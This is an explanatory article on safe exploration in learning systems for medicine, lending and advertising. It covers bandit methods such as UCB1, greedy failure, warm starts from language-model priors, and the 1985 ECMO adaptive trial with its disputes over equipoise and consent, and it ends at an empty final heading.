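# Unsafe exploration in medicine, finance and marketing, and how it holds back learning systems

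## What it means for a system to learn while in use

Hospitals, banks and advertisers use software for decisions that recur many times a day, such as how much of a drug to give, whether to grant a loan, or how much to bid for an advertising slot. Much of that software applies a rule that its makers fixed in advance. A learner, by contrast, changes how it decides based on the results of its own decisions. Often it can find out what an action does only by taking it, so some of its decisions are also trials on patients, borrowers and customers who did not come to take part in one.

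AI safety researchers call the problem of keeping such trials harmless "safe exploration". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists it among five practical research problems related to accidents in machine learning, and illustrates it with a fictional office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. This danger differs from that of a badly chosen goal, because a system with exactly the right objective can still do damage when it acts on too little data.

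### The basic terms

In an example adapted from *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a news website chooses which of two headlines for the same article to show each visitor. The headline it shows is the action. The reward is a number that records how well the action turned out, here 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "always show headline A" or "show A to readers on phones and B to everyone else".

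Before anyone installs a learner, the site already has some way of choosing, perhaps an editor's standing preference for A. This existing method is the baseline policy, and people judge the learner against it. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, observe that firms in marketing, healthcare and finance commonly have a well-tested, reliable baseline in production, but that it is often not the best policy available. The reason to consider a learner is that it might find a better one.

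Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best from the results so far, and exploration means choosing an action partly to find out its effect. The site needs some exploration because it gets clicks only on the headline it shows. If it always shows A, it will have no data to show that B does better. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the trade-off between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards and trying others that might give higher ones.

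The simplest way to balance trying uncertain actions against using the apparent best is epsilon-greedy, which picks an action at random in a small share of cases and the apparent best in the rest. Other methods take uncertainty into account when choosing what to try. An upper-confidence-bound method scores each action by the most optimistic value that is still plausible given the results, so that rarely tried actions continue to be tried. Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. In their standard form, none of these methods rules out dangerous actions, so whoever draws up the list of permitted actions has to exclude them.

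Regret measures what the learning cost: the total reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start. In the notation that Slivkins uses, with μ* for the average reward of the best action, μ(a) for the average reward of action a, and T for the number of decisions,

R(T) = μ* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

Suppose that headline A draws clicks from 5% of visitors and headline B from 8%, but nobody knows this. Over 1,000 visitors, a learner shows A 400 times and B 600 times, and can expect 20 + 48 = 68 clicks. Showing B every time would have brought an expected 80, so the regret is 12 clicks. If the site was showing A before, it would have expected 50 clicks without the learner, so it is 18 better off. If it was already showing B, the regret is the same, but the site is 12 clicks worse off.

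Regret and loss against the baseline are therefore different quantities, and in practice operators can observe only the second with any confidence. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that nobody can compute the true regret of a live system, because that requires knowing the best policy, which the system is meant to find. Operators usually do have records of the baseline's performance, so Garcelon and colleagues build their method around a limit on how far the learner may fall below it.

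### Bandit problems and reinforcement learning

In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses from a set of actions and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It typically sees only the reward of the action it chose. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out differently.

In reinforcement learning, an action brings a reward and may also change the situation the system faces at its next decision. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the total reward over the whole sequence of decisions, since an action that brings a high reward now can lead to worse results later.

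Strictly, a bandit problem is the one-step case of reinforcement learning. The difference is clearest in health research. An adaptive clinical trial assigns each new participant once, and what happens to one participant does not affect the next, so designers usually treat it as a bandit problem. But when a phone app decides several times a day whether to send the same person a walking suggestion, too many prompts today can lead that person to ignore or delete the app. Gazi and colleagues note that this disengagement limits how much such an app can explore.

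According to Slivkins, work on bandits began with the design of "ethical" medical trials, which were to yield useful data while minimising harm to patients. Medicine was exploring before it used software to do so. A conventional randomised trial explores at a fixed rate, and may assign half of its participants to each treatment until the end, even if one treatment is doing better. A bandit design shifts new participants towards the treatment that has done better so far, which is meant to reduce the number of people who receive the worse one.

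How much a system needs to explore depends on how much it can learn about the options it did not choose. Slivkins distinguishes three situations. A news site learns nothing about a headline it did not show, so it has to explore. A shop that sets prices learns a little more, since a customer who refuses one price would also have refused any higher one. An investor who picks one stock in the morning can look up in the evening how every other stock did, and so has little need to buy a stock just to see how it performs.

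### Learners, retrained systems and locked systems

Public discussion of "AI that learns" often mixes up three kinds of system. A full learner changes after every result, or almost every result, and takes some actions to gain information. A retrained system keeps the same rule for weeks or months, and then its makers fit a new version to the accumulated records. A locked system keeps its rule until its maker releases a new version, and people may distrust it simply because it is new.

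The literature's vocabulary is too broad to be helpful here. For example, *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, a March 2026 paper on European device law, uses "adaptive AI" both for systems that update themselves in real time and for systems that are periodically retrained. The US Food and Drug Administration drew more useful distinctions in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It placed medical software on a spectrum from locked to continuously adaptive, and split adaptation into a learning stage, in which the algorithm learns how to change its behaviour, and an updating stage, in which the changed version goes into use.

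A system that changes after every result acts on each change too soon for anyone to review it first. A system that is retrained in rounds leaves time for a check. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example using software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers began with a model trained on 8,134 patient records and retrained it in rounds, reaching 16,268 records after five of them. Before each release, a separate program decided whether to approve the new version, approve it with conditions, send it to clinicians for review, or reject it. In the last of ten rounds, the researchers fed in 25,000 deliberately corrupted records. The new version caught only 43% of sepsis cases, below the required minimum of 65%, and the program rejected it. The thresholds were illustrative and the data came from an archive, so the exercise shows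 how a check can stop a bad update before it is used on patients, but not how valuable the check would be in a hospital.

A retrained system does not explore in the strict sense, because between updates it gives each person whatever the current version rates best. This spares people from trials, but it can also leave mistakes uncorrected. A lender that refits its model every quarter to the loans it has granted never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a mistaken refusal can persist from version to version. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their approaches, raises a related concern about models that keep learning after release. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) asks manufacturers to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will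 shape the inputs for later operation.

How a system was built does not reliably show whether it is locked or learns while in use. Gazi and colleagues cite a program that beat champion human players of the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Its makers trained it by reinforcement learning, with all exploration and crashes confined to simulation, then raced it as a locked system that learned nothing further. Other projects mix the two approaches. Researchers have deployed HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, four times with different groups of adults, revising it along the way. In the general scheme that Gazi and colleagues propose, an algorithm learns from individual responses within a deployment, and people redesign it between deployments.

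By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning. Afdideh and colleagues report that such devices are generally locked once on the market. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) reports that China requires devices to be locked while in use. Under *Recital 155* of the EU's AI Act, monitoring after sale serves partly to catch problems in systems that keep learning once on the market.

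A new locked system also has an uncertain early period, because its operators do not yet know how it will perform on their own patients, with their own equipment and staff, and not because the system is trying anything out. IMDRF notes that scanner models, operating systems, patient demographics and local health policies can affect performance, and it suggests precautions for AI devices in general, including locked ones. One is silent testing, in which the device runs on live cases but clinicians do not see its outputs. Engineers in other industries call this shadow deployment. Other precautions are trial periods under human supervision and release at a few sites before the rest. Each can serve as a release gate, a condition that a system must meet before it gets wider use or less supervision.

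Operators apply the same gates to learners and to new locked systems, so the outcomes are easy to misread. A hospital that withdraws a locked alarm system after a bad first month has learned about that product in that hospital, but it has not observed any exploration. Any claim that the danger of exploration keeps learners out of use has to rest on cases in which the system was a learner, or in which someone declined to let it learn.

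### A dose, a loan and a bid

Three systems, one from each field, show how much the same definitions can cover.

| | Drug dosing | Lending | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | the dose to give | grant or refuse a loan, and on what terms | the bid for an advertising slot |
| Reward | the patient's health outcome | repayment with interest, less losses from default | revenue from the ad, less its price |
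| Baseline policy | standard care | the lender's current scoring rule | the current bidding rule |
| An exploratory action | a dose outside the usual one for such a patient | a loan to someone the current rule would refuse | an unusually high bid for an untested audience |
| Who is directly exposed | the patient | the lender and the borrower | the advertiser |

Automated insulin delivery is a familiar example of the dosing case. IMDRF describes a model that estimates present and future blood glucose from sensor readings and from behaviour such as meals and planned exercise. Another part of the device can use the estimate to set the dose. The device may well be locked. A learning version would also revise its dosing rule based on the patient's responses. This would be a reinforcement learning problem, because each dose changes the patient's state before the next one. The system would get data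 only on the effect of the dose it gave.

Lending is closer to a bandit problem, since a lender may decide on each applicant only once, but the reward can take years to arrive and a refusal produces no repayment record. In investment, by contrast, market prices show how the options an investor did not take performed, so the investor can learn a good deal without trading. This advantage shrinks for a trader whose orders are large enough to move the price, because the record does not contain the price that those orders would have produced.

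In advertising, results usually come faster and a single trial costs little. A losing bid shows that any lower bid would also have lost, but not whether the person would have bought anything if shown the ad. A fixed budget also links decisions, because money spent on exploration in the morning is not available for good opportunities in the afternoon.

All three systems raise the same practical questions of what the system may try, on whom, and who decides. What it may try is set by a list of permitted actions, which exploration methods take as given. The choice of people raises issues of exposure and consent. A participant in a clinical trial has normally agreed to take part in an experiment, whereas a loan applicant may not know that the lender is running one. Those who might decide include the physician, the lender's managers, the advertiser and the regulator of each field, and their say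 depends partly on how much the system does by itself. Amodei and colleagues observe that a system which only makes recommendations has relatively limited potential to cause harm, while one with direct control can do harm that people are not necessarily able to correct. For example, a physician can decline a suggested dose, but a pump that adjusts itself overnight delivers the dose while the patient is asleep.

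## Why a learner does worst at the start

Other things being equal, a pump that adjusts its own dose is most likely to get the dose wrong in its first days with a patient. In this early phase, a learner has too few results to tell good actions from bad ones, because estimates based on a handful of results are often wrong. Many exploration methods also favour the least-tried actions, whose dangers nobody has yet measured.

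### How a rule that rewards uncertainty chooses

The mechanism is easiest to follow in UCB1, an upper-confidence-bound method that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced. It applies to rewards between 0 and 1. The system tries every action once, and from then on takes whichever action has the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n).

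Here t is the number of decisions made so far, n is the number of times the system has taken this action, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is larger for actions that have done well. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks each time the system takes the action and grows slowly while it takes others.

Suppose a hospital has treated 100 patients, each with one of three drugs, and now lets UCB1 choose the drug for the next patient. Each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0. With t = 100, 2 ln t is about 9.21. The bonus is √(9.21/80) = 0.34 for the standard drug, which 80 patients received, and √(9.21/3) = 1.75 for the least-used alternative, which 3 patients received.

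| | Patients | Successes | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug | 80 | 56 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| Second drug | 17 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 1.21 |
| Alternative | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.75 | 2.09 |

The next patient gets the alternative, which did not help two of the three people who took it. If it keeps helping about one patient in three, UCB1 will give it to roughly ten patients in a row before its score drops below the second drug's. The hospital can expect three or four successes among those ten, compared with about seven on the standard drug.

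The score can exceed 1 because it is not a success rate but an estimate of how high the true average might plausibly be. UCB1 makes this estimate very generous. Auer and colleagues show that, for any given number of trials, the chance that the true average lies above the score is at most 1/t⁴, which is one in 100 million at t = 100. The wide margin guards against settling on the worse action. According to *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), which models people who learn from one another's choices, any method with a fixed, narrow allowance for uncertainty keeps a real chance of doing so.

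The same analysis shows why the losses come early. Over T decisions, the expected number of times UCB1 takes a given inferior action is at most 8 ln T / Δ² plus a small constant, where Δ is the gap between that action's average reward and the best one. Because a logarithm rises steeply and then flattens, about three quarters of the mistakes this limit allows in the first 10,000 decisions can occur in the first 1,000. Better design can reduce the total but not eliminate it, since Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically.

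The limit is also loose. If two drugs differ by 10 percentage points, 8 ln T / Δ² is larger than T until about the 7,100th patient, so the theorem does not rule out giving nearly every patient before then the worse drug. Actual results are usually much better, but the theorem could not prove to a hospital in advance that they would be.

Like the other standard exploration methods, UCB1 ignores danger. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that a more sophisticated method, which follows one exploratory plan over many steps, could do more harm than random actions. But they thought a little prior knowledge would often be enough to avoid the worst outcomes. For example, someone who knows only a little about tigers can tell that reading a book about them is safer than buying one.

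Engineers already hard-coded ways to avoid known dangers. A learning helicopter, for example, might have a fixed routine that takes over whenever it flies too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues expected this to work only where few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They doubted that a system running a power grid would meet those conditions. Their other suggestions included learning from expert demonstrations, exploring in simulation, and confining exploration to situations from which the system can recover. They also considered having a person check risky actions, but a learner may take too many, or act too fast, for anyone to judge them.

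### What happens without exploration

A purely greedy system always takes the action with the best average so far, so it never experiments deliberately. Suppose the hospital's standard drug helps 70% of patients and a new drug would help 80%. The new drug has a one-in-five chance of failing its first patient, which would leave it with an average of 0. The standard drug already has 56 successes, so its average can never fall that low, and the greedy system would never prescribe the new drug again. For every 1,000 later patients, the hospital could then expect 100 fewer successes than with the new drug.

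A failure on the second or third patient would also bring the new drug's average below 70%. After such a failure, the system might return to the new drug if the standard drug's average fell below the new drug's. Overall, the system has a 49% chance of dropping the better drug within three patients.

Starting with more trials of each action makes this less likely. The new drug would fail all of its first three patients only 0.8% of the time. But as *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) shows for a method with the same flaw, the chance never reaches zero, and expected regret still grows in proportion to the number of decisions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces the failure to missing feedback. If the greedy system could see the results of every action after each round, as a small investor can see share prices, it would keep getting evidence about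 the option it had rejected and could correct itself.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when greedy systems fail in general. They fail when the problem has a decoy, which is a possible but false picture of the rewards in which an inferior action looks best even though its own reward is described correctly. Once a greedy system settles on that action, every new result fits the false picture, so the system keeps choosing it. Decoys exist in most standard versions of the problem. The main exception is a system that sees a wide variety of people and whose rewards follow a simple formula, because the variety provides the information that exploration otherwise would. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) adds a second exception, showing that a greedy system can do better than an upper-confidence-bound method when there are many actions and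 comparatively few decisions. A shop with hundreds of similar products and a short season might reasonably not experiment at all.

Learning can fail even when users explore on their own. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a series of people who each make a few decisions, see all earlier results, and may experiment for their own benefit. Learning fails with some probability in essentially every case, and expected regret again grows in proportion to time. So someone has to explore on purpose, and Slivkins and colleagues note that the burden falls on the current user while the benefit goes mostly to later ones.

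### What lengthens or worsens the early phase

Having more actions to try can increase a learner's early losses. UCB1's limit on regret includes a separate term for each inferior action, so an advertiser who tests one good version of an ad against nine equally poor ones may lose nine times as much as one who tests it against a single poor version. Personalisation has a similar effect. If the best drug depends on the type of patient, the learner goes through a separate early phase for each type, except to the extent that results from one type carry over to another.

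Delayed results can turn a short run of bad choices into a long one. Suppose the hospital treats ten patients a week and learns only after six months whether a drug has worked. Until the next result arrives, UCB1 counts three results for the alternative, so the alternative's score stays above 2 and about 260 patients receive it. A designer can reduce this problem by taking pending cases into account. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes software that decides which language model should answer each request. The software treats a model as recently tried as soon as it sends the request, before the answer has been judged. This spreads the trials out, but the results still take just as long to arrive.

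Rare, severe effects are hard to learn about because they barely change an average. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 patients dies of it, and it takes about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one death. If a system scores a death like any other failure, these deaths lower the drug's success rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point in the long run.

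The designer could score a death as −100 instead. But UCB1 needs rewards between 0 and 1, so the whole scale would have to be compressed, and a difference of 10 percentage points in ordinary success would shrink to about 0.001. The limit on trials of the worse drug would then rise about 10,000-fold. In this scheme, a system made sensitive to deaths learns everything else far more slowly. Amodei and colleagues mention methods that optimise for the worst outcomes instead of the average, but these too need some information about outcomes that have hardly ever happened.

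A learner has more to learn when treatment is a sequence of decisions. If it distinguishes 100 patient conditions and five doses, it has 500 combinations to learn about. Some conditions arise only late in treatment, so a learner that explores only early in each patient's treatment may never gather data on them.

A system that explores may also perform acceptably on average across all its patients while giving one of them a whole course of poor treatment. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in simulations of sepsis and HIV treatment. They set a limit for each patient on how far the chosen treatment could fall short of what the data so far supported. In the sepsis simulation, an ordinary optimistic learner and a learner constrained only on its average performance both broke the limit much more often than a method built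 to respect it.

An experienced learner can become a beginner again when conditions change. UCB1's guarantee assumes that each action's average reward stays the same, but patients, prices and competitors change. A common remedy is to give old results less weight. In Taberner-Miller's system, a result keeps 37% of its weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000. At that rate, all past results together never count for more than about 333 new ones, so the system's uncertainty never falls below a certain level. The system also raises the exploration bonus of models it has not used lately by up to 14 times, which prompts it to try them again.

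In tests on 1,824 prompts, these trials let the system detect that a model had got worse and integrate a new one in about 142 requests. A version that never discounted old results might need hundreds or thousands of new ones to overturn an outdated estimate. A poor answer to one request does little harm, but a hospital that discounted its results this quickly would have to keep prescribing drugs it had already found to be inferior.

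### Starting from records, simulations or pretrained models

A system that starts from past records, expert demonstrations or a large pretrained model can still do badly at first. The hospital that switched on UCB1 had records of 100 patients, and its next patient still got the drug with the worst results. Records mostly cover what people already do, so they contain the fewest results for what a learner would try.

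A language model can fill some of these gaps by guessing how people would respond. In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (2024), training a bandit on model-generated choices before using it with real people cut early regret by 14–20%. *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) then tested how accurate the guesses need to be. One of its datasets came from a survey in which 1,970 Americans chose between pairs of hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. A bandit that started with 10,000 choices generated by GPT-4o had 11.5% less total regret than one that started with none. This probably understates the benefit, because the regret measure also includes individual choices that nobody could have predicted.

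When the researchers reversed 40% of the generated choices, the advantage shrank to 3%. With half reversed, regret was 8% higher than from a cold start, and with 70% reversed it was 32% higher. When the bandit started from only 1,000 generated choices, reversing 70% of them raised regret by just 8%. More starting data made a misleading start worse, because the bandit needed more real results to outweigh that data. Replacing choices at random, by contrast, never left the bandit clearly worse off than a cold start. The main danger is therefore a consistent bias. In *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019), learning from scratch also did best when all the starting examples were misleading.

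Bias also occurred without anyone adding it. On a survey about holiday destinations, starting from choices generated by Qwen 3 raised regret by about 2%, while starting from GPT-4o's lowered it by up to 4%. These effects are small, and newer models may predict people better. But Bayley and colleagues got larger gains from an earlier version of GPT-3.5 than from a later one, so an operator would have to check again how well the model predicts people after each update. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports that a poorly framed prompt can also raise regret, even when the model has relevant knowledge.

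A good start can carry over to unfamiliar cases. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) describes software that chooses how to move data between the processors of a computing cluster. Its developers tuned it on small clusters and tested it mostly on larger ones, with 100 decisions to learn from. The best versions that started from scratch had an average loss of 4.3–5.0%, against 1.6–2.2% for those that started from a model of communication costs. The improvement is probably due partly to the kind of knowledge involved, since a formula for these costs can still hold roughly when the cluster grows, whereas no such formula underlies a record of which drugs doctors prescribed.

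A pretrained system can also get worse once it begins to learn from its own decisions. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) examined 63 combinations of task, data and training method, mostly in simulated robotics. In 23 of them, the pretrained system performed substantially worse than the decisions in the data it had learned from. In 13 of those 23, resetting the system and training it again, with the original data still available, worked better than continuing from the pretrained system.

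Even a good pretrained policy may do badly at the start. *FORCE* (2026), a robotics paper, describes an "initial performance collapse" because the policy reaches situations missing from the records, where its estimates of what is worth doing are unreliable. Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, identify another cause. A system that no longer has its original data and keeps training itself to imitate recent behaviour quickly loses what it learned beforehand. Freezing the pretrained part prevented this in their simulations. However, Li and colleagues found that the techniques that best prevented an early decline also held back later improvement, so a hospital that cannot accept a bad first month may have to use a system that improves more slowly.

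Handing the decisions to a language model does not remove the need to explore. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 repeated choices between two equally rewarding options. The models tended to stay with one option, whereas people divide their choices about evenly in this task. This habit does no harm when the options are equal, but it could produce the greedy failure if one were better. Newer models may behave differently.

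Simulation gives the most encouraging results, because a system can make its worst mistakes there. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first trained a safety policy only to avoid failure. A second policy then explored, and the safety policy took over whenever the estimated risk became too high. Mistakes during exploration became very rare in tests on a simulated drone and a pole-balancing task. Both tasks include states where no action can prevent failure.

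The method relies on the world working the same way everywhere. A drone obeys the same physics in the next field, but a new patient may clear a drug from the body more slowly than anyone in the simulation did. Amodei and colleagues warned that a system in unfamiliar conditions can be highly confident and wrong. If the safety policy makes this error, it will rate a harmful dose as safe and will not step in.

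## Which losses count as harm, and who bears them

A learning system records a harmful dose and a wasted advertising slot in much the same way, as a low reward. The reward helps the system choose better next time, but it does not show whether anyone was hurt.

### Lost reward, risk and harm

Lost reward is how far the number a system is built to increase falls below what the best action or the baseline policy would have produced. Risk is the chance of a bad outcome, weighted by how bad it would be, and it exists before anyone knows the result. Harm occurs when a person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

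A news site that shows the duller headline loses clicks but does not harm its readers. A patient who takes an untested dose and recovers has taken a risk but has not been harmed. An advertising system that learns to show betting offers to compulsive gamblers may earn more by harming them, so a limit on lost reward would not stop it.

Whether a trial leaves a patient worse off "than they would otherwise have been" depends on the alternative used for comparison. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns patients to a new drug or its standard one, and the new drug turns out to be better. A patient who got the standard drug and stayed ill is no worse off than if there had been no trial, but may be worse off than if they had been assigned the new drug.

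### The same loss in three settings

| | Drug dosing | Lending | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | death of the patient | the lender loses the sum lent; the borrower defaults and may lose a home | the advertiser wastes its budget |
| Reversible? | often not | partly, over years | mostly |
| Can money compensate? | not for death, and only partly for lasting injury | yes for the lender, partly for the borrower | yes |
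| When damage shows | minutes to years | months to years | hours to weeks |
| Agreement to take part | normal in a clinical trial, less clear when a device adjusts itself | the lender chose to experiment; the borrower may not know | the advertiser may have agreed; viewers rarely know |

The table covers typical cases, and people whom a system affects indirectly can fare worse than it shows. An advertisement for a ruinous loan, for example, may cost the viewer far more than it costs the advertiser.

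Two very different experiments can each have an expected cost of $10,000. In one, an advertiser tries a new bidding rule on a million advertisement views and expects to lose one cent on each. In the other, a hospital gives a single patient a dose with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing them, and its analysts value a life at $10 million. A system that adds up expected dollars treats the two alike. But the advertiser can budget for a nearly certain loss of about $10,000, while the patient faces a small chance of dying.

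An average hides this difference. If a new dose kills one patient in 100,000 and sends the rest home a day sooner, the average outcome may well improve. A constraint on cumulative performance, which lets past gains offset later losses, could also allow the new dose.

Suppose the expected loss may not exceed $1 for any single view or patient. The advertising experiment's expected loss per view is a hundredth of that limit, while the hospital's expected loss per patient is 10,000 times the limit. To comply, the hospital would need a dose with at most a one-in-10-million risk of death. That dose would probably be close to what it already gives, so the hospital would learn more slowly.

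A limit on each patient's risk spreads the risk among patients but does not cap the number of deaths. If 10,000 patients each faced a one-in-10-million risk of death, all would be within the limit. The chance that at least one of them died would still be about one in 1,000, and the whole loss would fall on whoever died. The hospital would therefore also need an exposure limit, which caps how many people the new system may affect.

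### The 1985 ECMO trial

Statisticians still argue about a trial in which a simple learning rule decided which newborn babies would receive an unproven form of life support. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) drains blood from a baby's heart, passes it through an artificial lung and returns it to the body, so the baby's lungs can rest. Before the trial, doctors at three centres had tried it on 55 babies who were close to death. Of the 40 who weighed more than 2 kg, 28 survived.

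*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes how a University of Michigan team then sought randomised evidence. The team admitted only babies who, by its criteria, had at least an 80% chance of dying on conventional care (a ventilator and drugs). Because the team was reluctant to withhold a treatment it believed in, it chose a "randomised play-the-winner" rule, which shifts the odds of assignment towards whichever treatment is doing better.

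The rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. To choose each baby's treatment, the statisticians in effect drew a ball at random and put it back. They added an ECMO ball whenever a baby survived on ECMO or died on conventional care, and a conventional ball in the opposite cases. Once either treatment had gained ten balls, randomisation would stop and later babies would get that treatment.

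The first baby drew ECMO and lived. The second had a one-in-three chance of drawing conventional care, drew it and died. There were now three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and the next eight babies all drew ECMO and lived. Two more received ECMO under the stopping rule and also lived.

The usual summary, 11 babies against one, overstates the randomised evidence because the random draws assigned only ten babies, nine to ECMO and one to conventional care. "Survival" meant leaving hospital, and three of the 11 survivors later died. One died at 18 months, after a brain haemorrhage during ECMO had left severe damage. The other two had congenital conditions, a heart defect and a muscle disease.

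A split this lopsided was fairly likely from the start. Suppose every baby on ECMO would live and every baby on conventional care would die. The urn would then gain an ECMO ball after each baby. Of ten babies, the rule would assign an average of two to conventional care, with a 36% chance of assigning one or none. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have given better evidence, but under the same assumption they would have raised the average on conventional care from two babies to three, so about one more baby would have died.

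### What the trial proved

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that their study "proves that ECMO improves survival". Begg (1990), in *On inferences from Wei's biased coin design for clinical trials*, showed how much this conclusion depends on the method of analysis. For the same 12 babies, different methods gave p-values from 0.001 to 0.62, where the p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to ECMO if the two treatments were equally good.

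One standard test gives 0.083, or one in 12, which is the chance that the baby on conventional care would be the one to die if one baby was going to die regardless of treatment. Analyses that account for the urn give the highest figures. If a baby had survived on conventional care, later babies would have been more likely to be assigned to it, so a lone conventional patient was likely to be one who had died, even if the treatments were equally good.

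Other statisticians estimate the probability that ECMO was better, given the data and what people believed beforehand. Pawel and Held (2025), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, put it at 99% for someone who had ruled out the treatments being exactly equal, and at 86% for someone who had given that a 50% chance.

Most of the case for ECMO came from records outside the trial, which suggested that conventional care would have failed nearly all of these babies. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) calculates how a trial might have gone if researchers had relied on such records. If the true survival rates were 80% on ECMO and 20% on conventional care, the paper's optimal design would typically stop after two babies per treatment and have an 83% chance of declaring ECMO superior.

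A team at Harvard's hospitals did not think the evidence for ECMO was strong enough, so it began a second trial in 1986, which Ware (1989) defends in *Rejoinder*. The team randomised babies until four had died on one treatment, then gave all later babies the other. Four of the ten babies on conventional care died, while none of the nine on ECMO did. Of the 20 who received ECMO afterwards, one died. The 60% survival on conventional care was far above the 20% or less that earlier records suggested. Ten babies is a small sample, and the Michigan babies were generally sicker, but the result supports Ware's caution about relying on records.

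In the largest trial, held in Britain in the 1990s, researchers assigned 93 babies to ECMO and 92 to conventional care. Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* reports survival rates of 68% and 41%, respectively. Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001), in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, found that the benefit persisted at age four. The Michigan trial therefore identified the better treatment, but its clean split between survival and death greatly exaggerated the difference. At the British rates, about 25 fewer babies in the conventional group would have died if all 92 had received ECMO.

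According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020), clinical researchers made little use of such adaptive rules for the next 20 years, largely because of the controversy. This is an early case of a dispute holding back a learning method. Critics objected that the rule had assigned conventional care too rarely to convince anyone, not that it had exposed babies to a dangerous experiment.

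### Equipoise and consent

Doctors commonly justify randomisation by equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Clinical equipoise, a looser standard, requires only disagreement within the profession. It allows a doctor who favours ECMO to enrol a baby because other informed doctors favour conventional care.

Berry (1989), in *Ethics and ECMO*, argued that neither standard could justify the Harvard trial. He wrote that no reasonable doctor is ever certain and that the profession seldom agrees on anything, so the same reasoning would permit another trial after Harvard's. He would have given parents all the available information and let them choose, then compared the results with those of earlier patients.

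Ware had defended stopping randomisation after 19 babies by calculating that the chance of ECMO being inferior was only 1%, or 0.04% if he counted Harvard's earlier patients. Royall (1989), in *Comment*, applied the same method to the ten babies randomised in Michigan and got 1% and 0.003%. He argued that if those odds made it wrong to randomise a twentieth baby at Harvard, it had already been wrong to randomise the first.

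Ware accepted that the Michigan trial was important evidence, but thought ten babies were too few to decide how hundreds or thousands more should be treated. He noted that few treatments that do very well in uncontrolled studies turn out to be better in randomised ones, and his colleagues feared that ECMO would cause brain haemorrhages. Four outside reviewers wanted even more evidence. After the first ten babies of the second phase, they advised the team to resume randomising, but the team declined.

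The two sides were weighing different people's interests. The odds strongly favoured ECMO for the next baby, but removing the remaining doubt, especially about lasting injury, could considerably benefit the thousands who would follow.

A learner faces this conflict with every patient. A system that uses Thompson sampling and is 90% confident that one of two drugs is better still gives the other to one patient in ten. A hospital that relied on equipoise would have to decide how much confidence is enough to stop. Pawel and Held suggest, as an example, ending a trial when the probability that the treatment works exceeds 99%.

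Both ECMO trials used "randomised consent", in which researchers asked parents for permission only after random assignment, and only if their baby had been assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues argued that asking earlier would confuse distraught parents and leave them feeling guilty if their child died. Royall objected that the Harvard parents whose babies were assigned to conventional care never learned that a promising alternative existed, or that their baby had missed it through random assignment. Ware replied that the hospitals offered ECMO for this condition only within the trial, so telling these parents would not have given their babies access to it. He admitted that the policy conflicted with openness towards families.

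Automated experiments make consent even harder. In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues warned that autonomous systems that experiment on people pose distinct risks, and that some common safeguards do not work well on them. Consent may be one of these safeguards, because a consent form has to describe the experiment, and a learning system chooses what to try next only as results come in. An operator can at least tell people that the system experiments and what it is never allowed to try.

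### Early users and minority groups

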